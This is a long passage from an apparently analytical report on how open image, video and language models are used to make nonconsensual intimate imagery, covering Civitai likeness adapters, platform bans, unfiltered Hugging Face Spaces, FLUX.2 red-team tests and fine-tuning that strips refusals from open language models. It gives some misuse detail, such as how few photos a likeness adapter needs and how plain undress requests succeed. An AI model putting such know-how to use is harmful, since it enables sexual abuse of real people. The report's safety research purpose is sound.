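The researchers who tested erasure and immunization carried out the attacks themselves. Outside research, hobbyists did the fine-tuning, and many only wanted a model that was better at drawing anime or a character from a favourite game. By January 2025 they had published more than 230,000 models and adapters on Civitai, a hosting site for image-generation models. Tens of thousands of these files were for generating likenesses of real people.

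Hosting sites can take such files down, and Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. The ban seems to have made these models harder to find, but thousands of them reappeared on Hugging Face. Newer tools can also undress a person in a photograph without a model of that person.

### Full models, style adapters and likeness adapters

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected metadata on 40.6 million images and 231,252 models that Civitai's users had published since late 2022. Only 9,948 of the models could generate pictures on their own. The other 221,304, about 22 for every full model, were adapters, which need a full model to work.

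Some of the full models are base models that hobbyists retrained on explicit pictures. They draw nudity and sex better than the original models do, but the people they draw are not specific individuals.

A style adapter changes how a picture looks, for example by making it resemble a watercolour or a still from an anime film. Hobbyists also make adapters for outfits, poses and fictional characters.

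A likeness adapter teaches the model to draw one real person. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell report in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that making one can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Wagner and Cetinic estimate that about 15% of the adapters on Civitai were likeness adapters, which would be about 33,000.

The harm often comes from combining these files. One uploader may train a likeness adapter on ordinary photographs of a clothed person, while another retrains a full model on pornography that doesn't include that person. A user who loads both can make sexual images of the person, even if neither uploader intended it.

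Suppose a site hosts 100 explicit full models and 1,000 likeness adapters, each of a different person and all made for the same base model. Users can combine them in 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairings. Deleting half of either group leaves 50,000 pairings. If the site deletes half of the explicit models, users can still make sexual images of all 1,000 people. If it deletes half of the likeness adapters, it no longer offers a ready-made way to depict 500 of those people, and people who use the explicit models lawfully can still get them.

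### What hobbyists wanted

Much of the demand had nothing to do with real people. Wagner and Cetinic found that creators had tagged about 30% of the models "anime". The busiest group of related tags concerned characters from games and from series such as *Dragon Ball*, *One Piece* and *Gundam*. A general-purpose model may be able to draw a giant robot but not a particular one from a series, which an adapter can train it to draw.

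Civitai also let users pay for work they couldn't do themselves. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) sorted 4,847 of these paid requests by theme in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. Fictional characters made up 30% of the requests, and others were for scenery, clothing, logos or a particular artistic style.

Many users also wanted sexual pictures of invented adults, which do not count as NCII because they show nobody real. Civitai rated every image for explicitness, and Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of images above the mildest rating rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These figures overstate the amount of pornography, since the next rating up covers revealing clothes and violence. Software also assigned many of the ratings. Such software wrongly labels pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, and in a sample of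 about 40,000 images, a classifier identified roughly six women for every man.

Lawful users and people making NCII relied on the same tools. Programmers wrote applications with graphical interfaces so that hobbyists could use and train adapters without advanced technical skills. These applications work the same way whether an adapter depicts a cartoon robot or a former classmate. A hosting site therefore has to look at what an adapter depicts, because the file type doesn't show whether someone will use it to hurt anyone.

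### Counting the models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute made the best-known count of models of real people. They checked that models with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, then downloaded the metadata for all the models with that tag. They found almost 35,000 publicly available models, nearly all on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022.

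Wagner and Cetinic's estimate of 33,000 is close to this figure. The agreement is reassuring, but both groups relied on Civitai's metadata, so models mislabelled by their creators might be missing from both counts.

The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many models had tags or descriptions, such as "porn" or "sexy", that suggested sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate pictures to check this, because they considered it unethical to use models of people who had not consented.

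The widely quoted figure that 96% of the models target women comes from a separate part of the study. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of open models. They excluded copies of base models and rarely downloaded models, which left 15,349. They then checked the names and descriptions by hand and identified about 2,000 models of real people, judging each person's gender from the name.

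On Civitai, this part of the study excluded models with fewer than 250 downloads. The 96% therefore describes relatively popular models. A model of someone's colleague or former partner would rarely reach 250 downloads, so the study provides little evidence about the gender of private people depicted this way. Given what else researchers know about sexual deepfakes, it would be surprising if most of them were men.

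### What a download does not show

The 35,000 models were downloaded 15 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. This average doesn't measure how many people made sexual images of each victim.

Two models with the same download count can have caused very different amounts of harm. A download shows only that someone fetched a file. The same person may have fetched it several times, and collectors may have saved thousands of files they never used. Some people wanted to put a film star in a joke picture or a fantasy costume, but a single download is enough to generate thousands of sexual images.

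Tags are also a poor guide to intent. Civitai did not allow sexually explicit images of real people, so a creator who expected sexual use had a reason not to advertise it. Counting models with sexual tags will miss those creators and include some who added "sexy" to attract attention to an adapter that people used for ordinary portraits.

The largest gap in these counts is unpublished adapters. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate can train an adapter at home and has no reason to upload it. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues describe their findings as probably "the tip of the iceberg." The true number of models is higher, but we can't estimate how much higher from the published ones, because people who make adapters of celebrities may differ greatly from those who target someone they know.

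The counts do show that likeness adapters were easy to get. Until May 2025, someone who wanted one of a well-known actress could probably find it by searching a site with 12 to 13 million visitors a month.

### Civitai's early rules

Civitai at first allowed models of real people on certain conditions. Pages that offered or requested a person's likeness could display a notice that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed. The notice also included instructions for the depicted person, or a legal representative, to request the page's removal.

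These conditions applied only to what people posted on Civitai. At home, people usually combined an adapter with an explicit full model. The offer of removal also put the burden on the depicted person, who first had to learn that the model existed. A famous actress may employ people to look for such models, but an Instagram user with a few thousand followers probably doesn't.

Ghosh and colleagues tested how consistently Civitai applied its rules to paid requests. A customer described what they wanted and offered a reward in Civitai's virtual currency, which cost a dollar per thousand units. Other users competed for the reward. The researchers collected the requests publicly listed from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for an adapter, which the customer could reuse, and most of the others asked for finished images.

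A language model sorted the requests, and a person checked every one that appeared to involve someone real. That left 323 requests for real people, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men.

Most customers did not openly ask for anything sexual. Judging by Civitai's ratings and the wording of the requests, 299 of the 323 requests were work-safe. This may reflect the rules more than what the customers wanted, since the researchers could not see how anyone used the finished adapters. They may also have missed some explicit requests. OpenAI's models refused to process the most explicit pictures, so for requests that Civitai had rated as adult, the language model saw only the title and description.

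Civitai's notice appeared on 86% of the work-safe requests for real people but on only 58% of the explicit ones. There were only 24 explicit requests, so ten pages lacked the notice. Civitai had banned this material altogether and should not have had any such pages.

In four cases, the customer claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. One customer made this claim only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai had no procedure for checking such claims, and the supposed spouse had no way to confirm or deny consent.

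A few dollars was evidently enough to get a stranger to train a model of somebody. Customers paid an average of $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest, and the rewards that the researchers could trace totaled about $27,000. Comments on the requests suggest that some customers also paid people privately, which would make the real total higher.

In August 2024 Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests were still on the site when they wrote their paper. Some may have been old pages that Civitai never took down, but deleting them would have been a basic part of enforcing the ban.

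### Payment companies and the May 2025 ban

In May 2025 Civitai extended its ban on content depicting real people to the whole site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors.

Civitai sold its virtual currency for dollars, so it relied on a payment processor. Processors have no technical control over image generators, but one that objects to part of a site can threaten to stop serving all of it. Civitai then had to weigh its likeness adapters against its income from the rest of the site, including from the many users who only wanted anime.

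Pressure on Civitai could do more than Kickstarter's suspension of the Unstable Diffusion campaign, because Civitai hosted tens of thousands of the files in question and could delete them.

Researchers had been calling for such a change. Hawkins and colleagues had published their count on May 7. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) welcomed the ban in a May 27 update to the study's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. They expected Civitai to remove all 35,000 models once it implemented the new policy.

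The drawback of relying on payment companies is that they act in their own commercial interests and could use the same threat against lawful pornography or anything else they consider risky. In this case they achieved what the site's own rules had not, but they are a poor substitute for rules that a site is required to enforce.

### Where the models went

Users had saved many of the models that Civitai banned. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Others may survive in private collections or on smaller sites.

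Hugging Face's content policy also forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there that were explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Their purpose was clear from their file names, so the company could have found them with a simple text search.

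Others moved to places with fewer rules. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 comments from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI images. All were posted between June 9 and November 21, 2025. On 4chan, they followed a recurring discussion in which people made and traded sexual images of real people. They labelled 400 comments by hand and the rest with software, without looking at any of the pictures.

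Participants kept guides and linked them again each time the discussion restarted. The guides led to 156 adapters depicting 141 celebrities, all women. People shared the files directly between their computers, so no hosting site could delete them. Many of the guides have since gone offline, though participants could presumably post new ones.

A collection of 156 adapters is tiny next to Civitai's 35,000. It covers some of the most sought-after celebrities but can't replace a searchable catalogue that also included minor influencers. In July 2025 one participant complained that since Civitai's ban they had had to make new adapters privately, and that they couldn't find any for two celebrities.

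Medeiros and colleagues also found that mentions of models, adapters and related resources rose in July and August 2025. They suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed activity onto 4chan, but the evidence for this is weak. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they cannot compare discussion before and after it. The increase came two months after the ban and did not last. The United States also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing NCII, in the same month as the ban, so it is harder to attribute any change to Civitai.

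Unanswered requests for help are better evidence that losing a catalogue matters. Participants posted 17,702 requests for someone to make an image, and only 62 (0.4%) received an answer. The software probably missed some answers, and others may have been sent in private messages. Still, most people who could not make the images themselves seem not to have got them in the public discussion.

The researchers identified 71 named users who first took part in other ways and then began posting generated images during the study. Of these, 40 had previously interacted with a participant who taught others. This does not prove that the teaching led them to start posting images, because the researchers did not compare them with similar users who had no such contact. More than 95% of the comments were anonymous, so the named users may also not be typical.

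Hosting sites can do little about adapters of private people. One participant claimed to have made adapters of "every girl I know" by following the same guide that others used for celebrities. Making such an adapter takes a base model, some photographs and instructions, all of which were available without Civitai.

The ban probably made likeness adapters harder for casual users to get, while committed users kept their copies or made new ones. Nobody knows how much it reduced the number of sexual images people made. Ghosh and colleagues' data end before the ban, and they left the new policy's effect on behaviour to later research. In October 2026, Medeiros said that people were still posting such images on 4chan, according to the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images*.

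### Editing a photograph without an adapter

Many people who want these images don't want to train a model. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned commercial "nudify" apps, which charge a fee to digitally undress a person in an uploaded photograph. About two-thirds contained referral links, which typically earned the poster free credits. The study counted 54 such apps.

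Open image-editing models can do the same thing. A user supplies a photograph and describes the change in words. The model takes the person's likeness from the photograph rather than from an adapter, so a ban on likeness adapters does not prevent this.

Hugging Face lets anyone publish such a model as a Space, a small application that runs in a web browser, so visitors can use the model without downloading or installing it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how easily people could use Spaces to make NCII.

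Researchers first tested the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest in its image-editing category. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a plain six-word request to undress the person. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

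The test was small, with one request to each of nine models, but the researchers used no tricks. The two models that did not comply might have done so with different wording.

A separate review covered up to 100 of the most popular Spaces in each of 14 categories. For those that produced images or video, a language model searched the source code for safeguards. It found that only 3% checked their output and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. Those that checked their output usually used the filter from Stable Diffusion 1.

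The language model may have made mistakes. It also checked only for safeguards that the Space's author had written into the code, so it would have missed a refusal built into the model itself. But seven of nine leading models complied, so such refusals were probably uncommon.

Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week to find out what visitors wanted. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of those (about 650 requests, or six in ten of the total) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture.

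Women were the target in 95% of these cases, much as in the studies of Civitai. Unlike the models on Civitai, the requests rarely involved famous people, with only 3.6% concerning someone recognizable. The researchers could not tell how many of the other targets were real and how many were AI-generated.

According to the report, 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives a figure of up to 4.5%. That may be a share of all requests rather than only the sexual ones, which would explain most of the difference. On either figure, about 50 requests would have produced CSAM if the Spaces had worked.

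The researchers think 73% underestimates the explicit use of such Spaces, because they did not advertise theirs for sexual purposes. But it may be too high. They did not record who sent each request, and someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again. Explicit requests may also be overrepresented because people whom ChatGPT or Gemini refuse have to look elsewhere, while people who want to remove a background can use those services. The experiment shows that a tool without safeguards attracts many abusive requests within a week, but not what share of Hugging Face's users make them.

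### Hugging Face's reply

In a letter to Hugging Face on July 30, 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan summarized the company's answers to questions from the magazine WIRED (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

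Hassan asked the company to explain the technical obstacles by August 20. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

The company's claim is plausible, though limited. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, and other people wrote the code for most of them. A filter for the whole platform would have to recognize prompts and pictures in many different programs. OpenAI had a much easier task with DALL-E 2, because it wrote the one program that everyone used.

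Hugging Face could find the worst tools by testing the Spaces themselves, without inspecting every request. On August 5, AI Forensics (2026) updated the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* to describe a prototype that automatically tried Spaces and identified those that could produce NCII. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain that checking for nudity isn't enough, because people can make sexual images with consent. The test also has to verify that the person in the result is still recognizable as the person in the original photograph.

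Such a test would let Hugging Face remove a dangerous Space or require its author to add a filter. The author could change the code after passing, so the company would have to repeat the test. It would also have to decide how to treat general editing tools, which can undress someone in a photo but might mostly be used to restore old photographs. For these tools, requiring a filter seems more sensible than removal.

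Visitors to a Space could not switch off such a filter. Some could still run an open model at home without it, but the filter would stop those who depend on a free browser tool.

Hugging Face left up models whose file names advertised pornography of celebrities, and technical limits don't explain why. In November 2026, after Nvidia bought Hugging Face, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a similar problem with language models. Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

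## Later open releases: Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and video generators

By 2024, developers of open image generators could see what had happened to Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, but they made uneven use of that knowledge. Stability AI filtered its training data again and released a model that produced images of people with mangled bodies. Black Forest Labs, which several of Stable Diffusion's creators founded, eventually added safety training and paid for outside tests. Developers of open video generators mostly reported very few safety measures.

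### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the woman on the grass

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on June 12, 2024. It had two billion weights, few enough to run on a home computer, and the company promised it would fix many of the usual faults in hands and faces. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reported that users soon filled Reddit's Stable Diffusion section with images of mangled hands and women whose bodies were upside down. A woman lying on grass became the best-known example of what the model could not draw.

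Many users blamed *Stable Diffusion 3*'s badly drawn people on the removal of sexual images from its training data, and they had some grounds for this. The model's research paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), states that the developers used detection software to filter out explicit images before training at scale. Version 2.0 had also drawn people badly after a filter removed many pictures of them. Stability AI admitted in its *License Update* that the problems mainly involved "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". An overcautious filter could make some poses rare, since a picture of a person lying down probably looks more like an explicit image than one of a person standing up. But the company did not say why those poses were rare.

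Stability AI used other safety measures besides the filter. Its question-and-answer page *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* mentions "embedded safeguards" and says that the company trained the model to resist attempts to make unsafe content. Such training might spoil pictures that come close to a forbidden subject, even if the model has seen plenty of people lying down. One user in the Hugging Face discussion *Girl lying on the grass* complained that pictures turned into a mess whenever the prompt approached something that might count as unsafe. Others got better-formed bodies by putting adult terms in the negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not show. These are anecdotes, but the embedded safeguards would explain them at least as well as missing training data would.

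Some users also reported much better pictures from the larger version, which ran on Stability AI's servers. The research paper describes the same filtering for models of up to eight billion weights. If both versions learned from the same filtered data, filtering alone cannot explain the failure, although a larger model might learn better from few examples.

Stability AI announced the next version, Stable Diffusion 3.5, in October 2024 with a picture of a woman lying on grass. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) took the picture as a joke at the company's expense. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* concedes that the June release had fallen short. It describes changes to the network that made training more stable and fine-tuning easier, but it describes no change to the data filter, so the cause of the mangled bodies remains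 unsettled.

### What filtering cost in a controlled test

If filtering had ruined Stable Diffusion 3, other developers would have a strong reason not to filter. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether filtering harms a model by training the same image model on versions of a dataset with different shares of unsafe pictures. The full set had about eight million pictures, all made by other image generators. A classifier flagged 1.2% of them, about 96,000, for reasons including nudity, violence, hate and weapons.

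Removing all 96,000 made no measurable difference to three standard measures of picture quality. This is evidence that filtering need not ruin a model, but it does not show that the filter in Stable Diffusion 3 was harmless. The filter tested here removed only 1.2% of the data, and overall quality scores can miss damage to particular subjects, as with the playgrounds in Creţu's experiment. People lying on grass could be another such subject. Friedrich also works at Black Forest Labs, which filters its own data and has an interest in the answer.

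The researchers gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them for unsafe pictures. Removing the flagged images modestly reduced the unsafe share of the output, from 20.6% to 16.6%. When unsafe pictures made up 9.6% of the training data, the share rose to 26.4%. Their proportion mattered rather than their number, since the same 96,000 pictures in a set of one million, also 9.6%, produced 26.2%.

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe, regardless of its training data. Thorn had expected data separation to protect ordinary users from accidental abusive images, but unsafe pictures were too rare in this test for separation to prevent many.

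Even after Friedrich and colleagues filtered more strictly, removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. They suspect that composition is responsible. When they fine-tuned the filtered model on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from filtering. A hobbyist could therefore undo the benefit of filtering by accident. Some of the rise may come from the switch to real photographs, because a filtered model trained on real pictures from the start also produced more unsafe output, 23.1%.

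### A licence that Civitai took seriously

On June 17, 2024, five days after the release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Civitai temporarily banned it for commercial reasons, along with any model that users had trained on its pictures. Stability AI had made the model free only for non-commercial use and asked professionals to buy a licence. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, thought the terms gave Stability AI too much power over models that hobbyists derived from it. Stability AI was in financial trouble, and Maier feared that a future owner of the rights might demand fees or force the removal of most of those models.

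Stability AI relented and revised its licence to let businesses with annual revenues of up to $1 million use the model for free. It also promised never to make people delete their fine-tuned models as long as they followed the law and the company's rules.

Civitai is a business that can be sued, unlike a person using a model at home. It reacted within days to a clause about money, though it had tolerated likeness adapters for years. A developer might have similar leverage to make hosting sites enforce safety terms, at least while those sites wanted its models.

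### FLUX.1

Black Forest Labs released its first open models, FLUX.1, in August 2024, and hobbyists quickly adopted them. Nine months later, Hawkins and colleagues included Flux in their search for likeness models. Kamachee and colleagues name Flux and Stable Diffusion as the main image models behind realistic sexual deepfakes.

Concept erasure methods, which researchers had developed mostly on Stable Diffusion 1, did not always work as well on later models. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that a nudity detector recorded 460 detections for an unmodified FLUX model. ESD reduced this total by only 18%, to 375, compared with a reduction of 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A method listed as EA reduced it to 126. Another older technique, UCE, reduced it to 162, so a method's age alone did not determine how well it worked. The two ESD tests may have used different prompts and ways of counting, but the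 gap is large enough to suggest that developers cannot assume an erasure method will work on a new design.

FLUX.1 Kontext edits existing pictures according to written instructions. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that a detector found exposed body parts hundreds of times in the model's edits of unsafe AI-generated pictures. Because the original pictures were already unsafe, the test does not show how easily Kontext can be used to undress someone.

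Faster models are also harder to clean up. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both come in fast versions, which are copies trained to do in one to four steps what the originals do in dozens. *Haste Makes Waste?* found that these copies often produced more unsafe pictures than the originals and that erasure worked less well on them. One likely reason is that training builds guidance into the weights of the fast versions. ESD relies on comparing a model's predictions with and without the concept's name, and the built-in guidance distorts that comparison.

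The study's own erasure method lowered the share of unsafe pictures from the fast model FLUX Schnell to 4.6%, while the earlier methods left it at 16.1% or higher. Fast models suit home computers best, so developers have good reason to test them separately.

### FLUX.2 and the tests its developer paid for

Black Forest Labs (2025) announced FLUX.2 on November 25, 2025. The following February, Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) described its safeguards. The company had filtered nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data, along with known CSAM, which the Internet Watch Foundation helped it identify. It then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress NCII and CSAM, both when generating pictures from text and when altering uploaded ones. The licence for its most capable open models requires people who run them to use a filter, and the company supplies one.

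Black Forest Labs also hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the five FLUX.2 models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, including disguised requests and instructions to undress a clothed person or make someone look younger. Human reviewers judged the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its models failed less than a tenth as often as other leading open models, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Safety fine-tuning had reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

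If those earlier versions were already trained on filtered data, as the company's account implies, that last figure also means that filtering had left most of the failures for fine-tuning to remove.

How much a tenfold reduction slows someone down depends on the starting point. If 30% of attempts succeed on a rival model and 3% on FLUX.2, a person who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 9 attempts on the rival model and 99 on FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs published failure rates only relative to the worst model, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the actual rates.

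More importantly, Cinder did not test what happens after fine-tuning or with a LoRA adapter. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and says it expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that an attacker needs. They may, but earlier data filters and erasure methods held up poorly against retraining, so this expectation deserves little weight without a test.

The licence duties also do not apply to the two smallest FLUX.2 models, which the company released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use a model for. Both belong to the klein group, which the company expects people to run at home more than any other. However, the klein models had the fewest failures in Cinder's tests, even though some of them are fast versions. Developers can apparently avoid much of the usual safety loss by checking a model before and after speeding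 it up.

Few others seem to have followed. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, Qwen-Image, Z-Image and GLM-Image. Across 17 models, the unsafe share of output rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm content rose fastest, so the trend is not mainly about sexual images. Part of the rise may be because newer models follow prompts better, including unsafe ones.

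### Open video generators

A video generator works much like an image generator but has to keep a face and body consistent from one frame to the next. Kamachee and colleagues argue that video generators reached the point in 2025 that image generators had reached in 2022, and that the same pattern of misuse followed.

To find out which models people used for explicit videos, they took the ten open model families with more than 10,000 Hugging Face downloads in the preceding month, as of October 2025. They counted search hits for each model on six Reddit communities (three general and three explicit), on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. For each place, they calculated each model's share of the non-explicit hits and of the explicit hits. The two shares would be about equal if people chose a model for explicit videos no more than for anything else.

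The table gives the non-explicit share first and the explicit share second.

| Model | Reddit hits | Models on Civitai and archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% / 40% | 41% / 62% | 91% / 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% / 46% | 9% / 8% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% / 6% | 24% / 16% | 3% / 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11% / 0.5% | 3% / 6% | 6% / 1% |

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounts for 94% of the explicit videos in the last column and 91% of the non-explicit ones, so the 94% mostly reflects how popular Wan was among people posting videos from these models on Civitai. The other two columns are better evidence that people preferred it for explicit material. Its share of hits was two and a half times as high on the explicit Reddit communities as on the general ones, and its share of models was one and a half times as high for explicit material as for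 non-explicit material.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people used all four models disproportionately for explicit content. However, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each had a larger explicit than non-explicit share in only one of the three columns of data. Stable Video Diffusion had the largest explicit share on Reddit, ahead of Wan, but its explicit share among models on Civitai did not exceed its non-explicit share.

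Search hits are a rough measure because they count mentions and files rather than people, and a search for "Wan" may also return results about Obi-Wan Kenobi. More importantly, the researchers used explicit videos in general as a stand-in for NCII, because looking for NCII directly raises legal and ethical problems. Their figures therefore indicate which tools were available for abuse, but not how much abuse each one caused.

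The researchers also read what the ten developers had published about safeguards. Alibaba gave them one sentence in its technical report, saying that it had scored all its training data for explicit content and filtered it. The reports for Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video do not mention such filtering, although the licences for the first two forbid NCII. None of the ten described safety fine-tuning or erasure, or reported testing a model after someone had retrained it. The researchers wrote to all ten, but only the developers of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that they had done some filtering and testing.

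A developer may have done more than it published, and the researchers read only English documents. Still, Alibaba's filter evidently did not stop Wan from becoming a favourite for explicit videos. Nobody outside the company knows whether the filter was too weak or whether hobbyists restored what it had removed. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters made to improve video models or specialize them in explicit content.

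Keeping a model on a company's servers helps only if the company wants to prevent misuse. xAI deliberately allowed its closed generator, Grok Imagine, to make explicit videos. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor to make sexualized pictures of others without their consent, and Grok produced as many as 7,751 sexualized images an hour.

### The 26,362% rise

The most widely quoted figure on AI video abuse comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). It reports a 26,362% rise in realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025. The foundation's analysts had found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, so the increase was

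(3,440 − 13) / 13 ≈ 263.6

or about 26,362%. The percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was so small. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024 instead of 13, the rise would have been about half as large, and the situation in 2025 would have been just as bad.

The foundation had counted about 1,300 videos by July 2025, according to its *Major increase in child sexual abuse videos made with AI* (2025), so it found more than 2,000 in the rest of the year. It placed 65% of the year's AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

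The Internet Watch Foundation's later report, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), revises the number of videos in 2025 to 3,443 and puts AI images and videos together at 8,029, only 14% more than in 2024. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, and about 4,600 still images in 2025, so analysts found roughly a third fewer AI stills while videos multiplied. Offenders may have moved from stills to video as the tools improved, but the figures count only what analysts found, and a change in where they looked could also explain the shift.

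Neither report says which generators made the videos. The timing fits the release of capable open video models, including Wan, but the counts cannot show how many of the videos came from them.

### Does friction help?

Kamachee and colleagues accept that no safeguard on an open model is perfect but argue that developers should add safeguards anyway. They argue that making misuse slower or harder reduces the total amount of abuse, even if determined people get through. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering children out of the training data gives open models no protection. Both conclusions can be right because the two groups measured different things.

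Creţu's group found that a filter makes almost no extra work for one person who can fine-tune a model. Kamachee's group looked at what whole communities use. Most people in them have less skill, and many will use whatever is easiest.

Their main evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. On Civitai they found 37,075 models tagged as explicit for version 1 and only 186 for version 2. Most of this 199-fold difference arose because hobbyists had abandoned version 2 for almost every purpose. The ratios they report imply that version 1 also had about 81 times as many non-explicit models. For every 100 non-explicit models, version 1 had 49 explicit ones and version 2 had 20, a gap of about two and a half times.

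The filter may also account for part of the 81-fold difference, since it was one reason people disliked version 2. But those people could still use version 1.5, so the comparison is not evidence that anyone made fewer explicit pictures overall.

SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, complicates the argument further. It had 69 explicit models for every 100 others, the highest ratio of the three. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on explicit pictures, though the company did not state this in SDXL's technical report. But according to 404 Media, Maier complained in December 2023 that Stability AI had filtered adult content out of SDXL and made it worse at depicting bodies. If he was right, a filtered model became a favourite for explicit pictures once hobbyists thought it was worth retraining.

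A study of online piracy, cited as support from outside AI, found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find pirated copies. This shows that small obstacles change what casual users do. But someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, whereas there is no lawful version of a sexual deepfake of a classmate. Some people would give up, and others might keep looking for longer than they would for a film.

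How well a filter keeps working depends largely on whether people share ways around it. If 1,000 people want to make sexual images with a filtered model and only 20 know how to retrain it, the filter stops the other 980 as long as those 20 keep their work to themselves. If one of them publishes an adapter where the others can find it, the filter stops hardly anyone. The work that Creţu's group measured has to be done only once, so a developer's filter is much more effective when hosting sites remove the adapters that undo it.

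Those sites have been slow to remove models. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Hugging Face left some models of real people online for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. In May 2026 the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that often accompany abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. Many of those results are probably not abusive, since one of the terms was "realistic".

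Teenagers make up a substantial share of the people creating these images and often have little technical skill, so obstacles to retraining should deter them most. Nudify apps let them avoid those obstacles, because an app's operator can retrain a model once for all its customers. The revenue from those customers can cover a good deal of extra work.

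## Removing refusals from open language models

Stable Diffusion 1 drew whatever the prompt described, and a separate filter checked the picture afterwards. Developers of open language models instead train the model itself to refuse, so it usually declines requests for help with a crime. This safeguard is part of the weights that people download.

Refusals are trained into a language model, so nobody can remove them simply by leaving out a program, as they can with a separate safety filter. But in October 2023, three months after Meta released its open model Llama 2, two groups of researchers showed that a little fine-tuning removed most of its refusals. By 2026 hobbyists had published thousands of language models altered to stop refusing.

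### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Developers then fine-tune the model to act as an assistant. This includes refusal training, which uses examples of harmful requests, such as one for a scam email, paired with polite refusals.

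For a request u and a desired answer a, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to reduce

−log p(a | u; θ)

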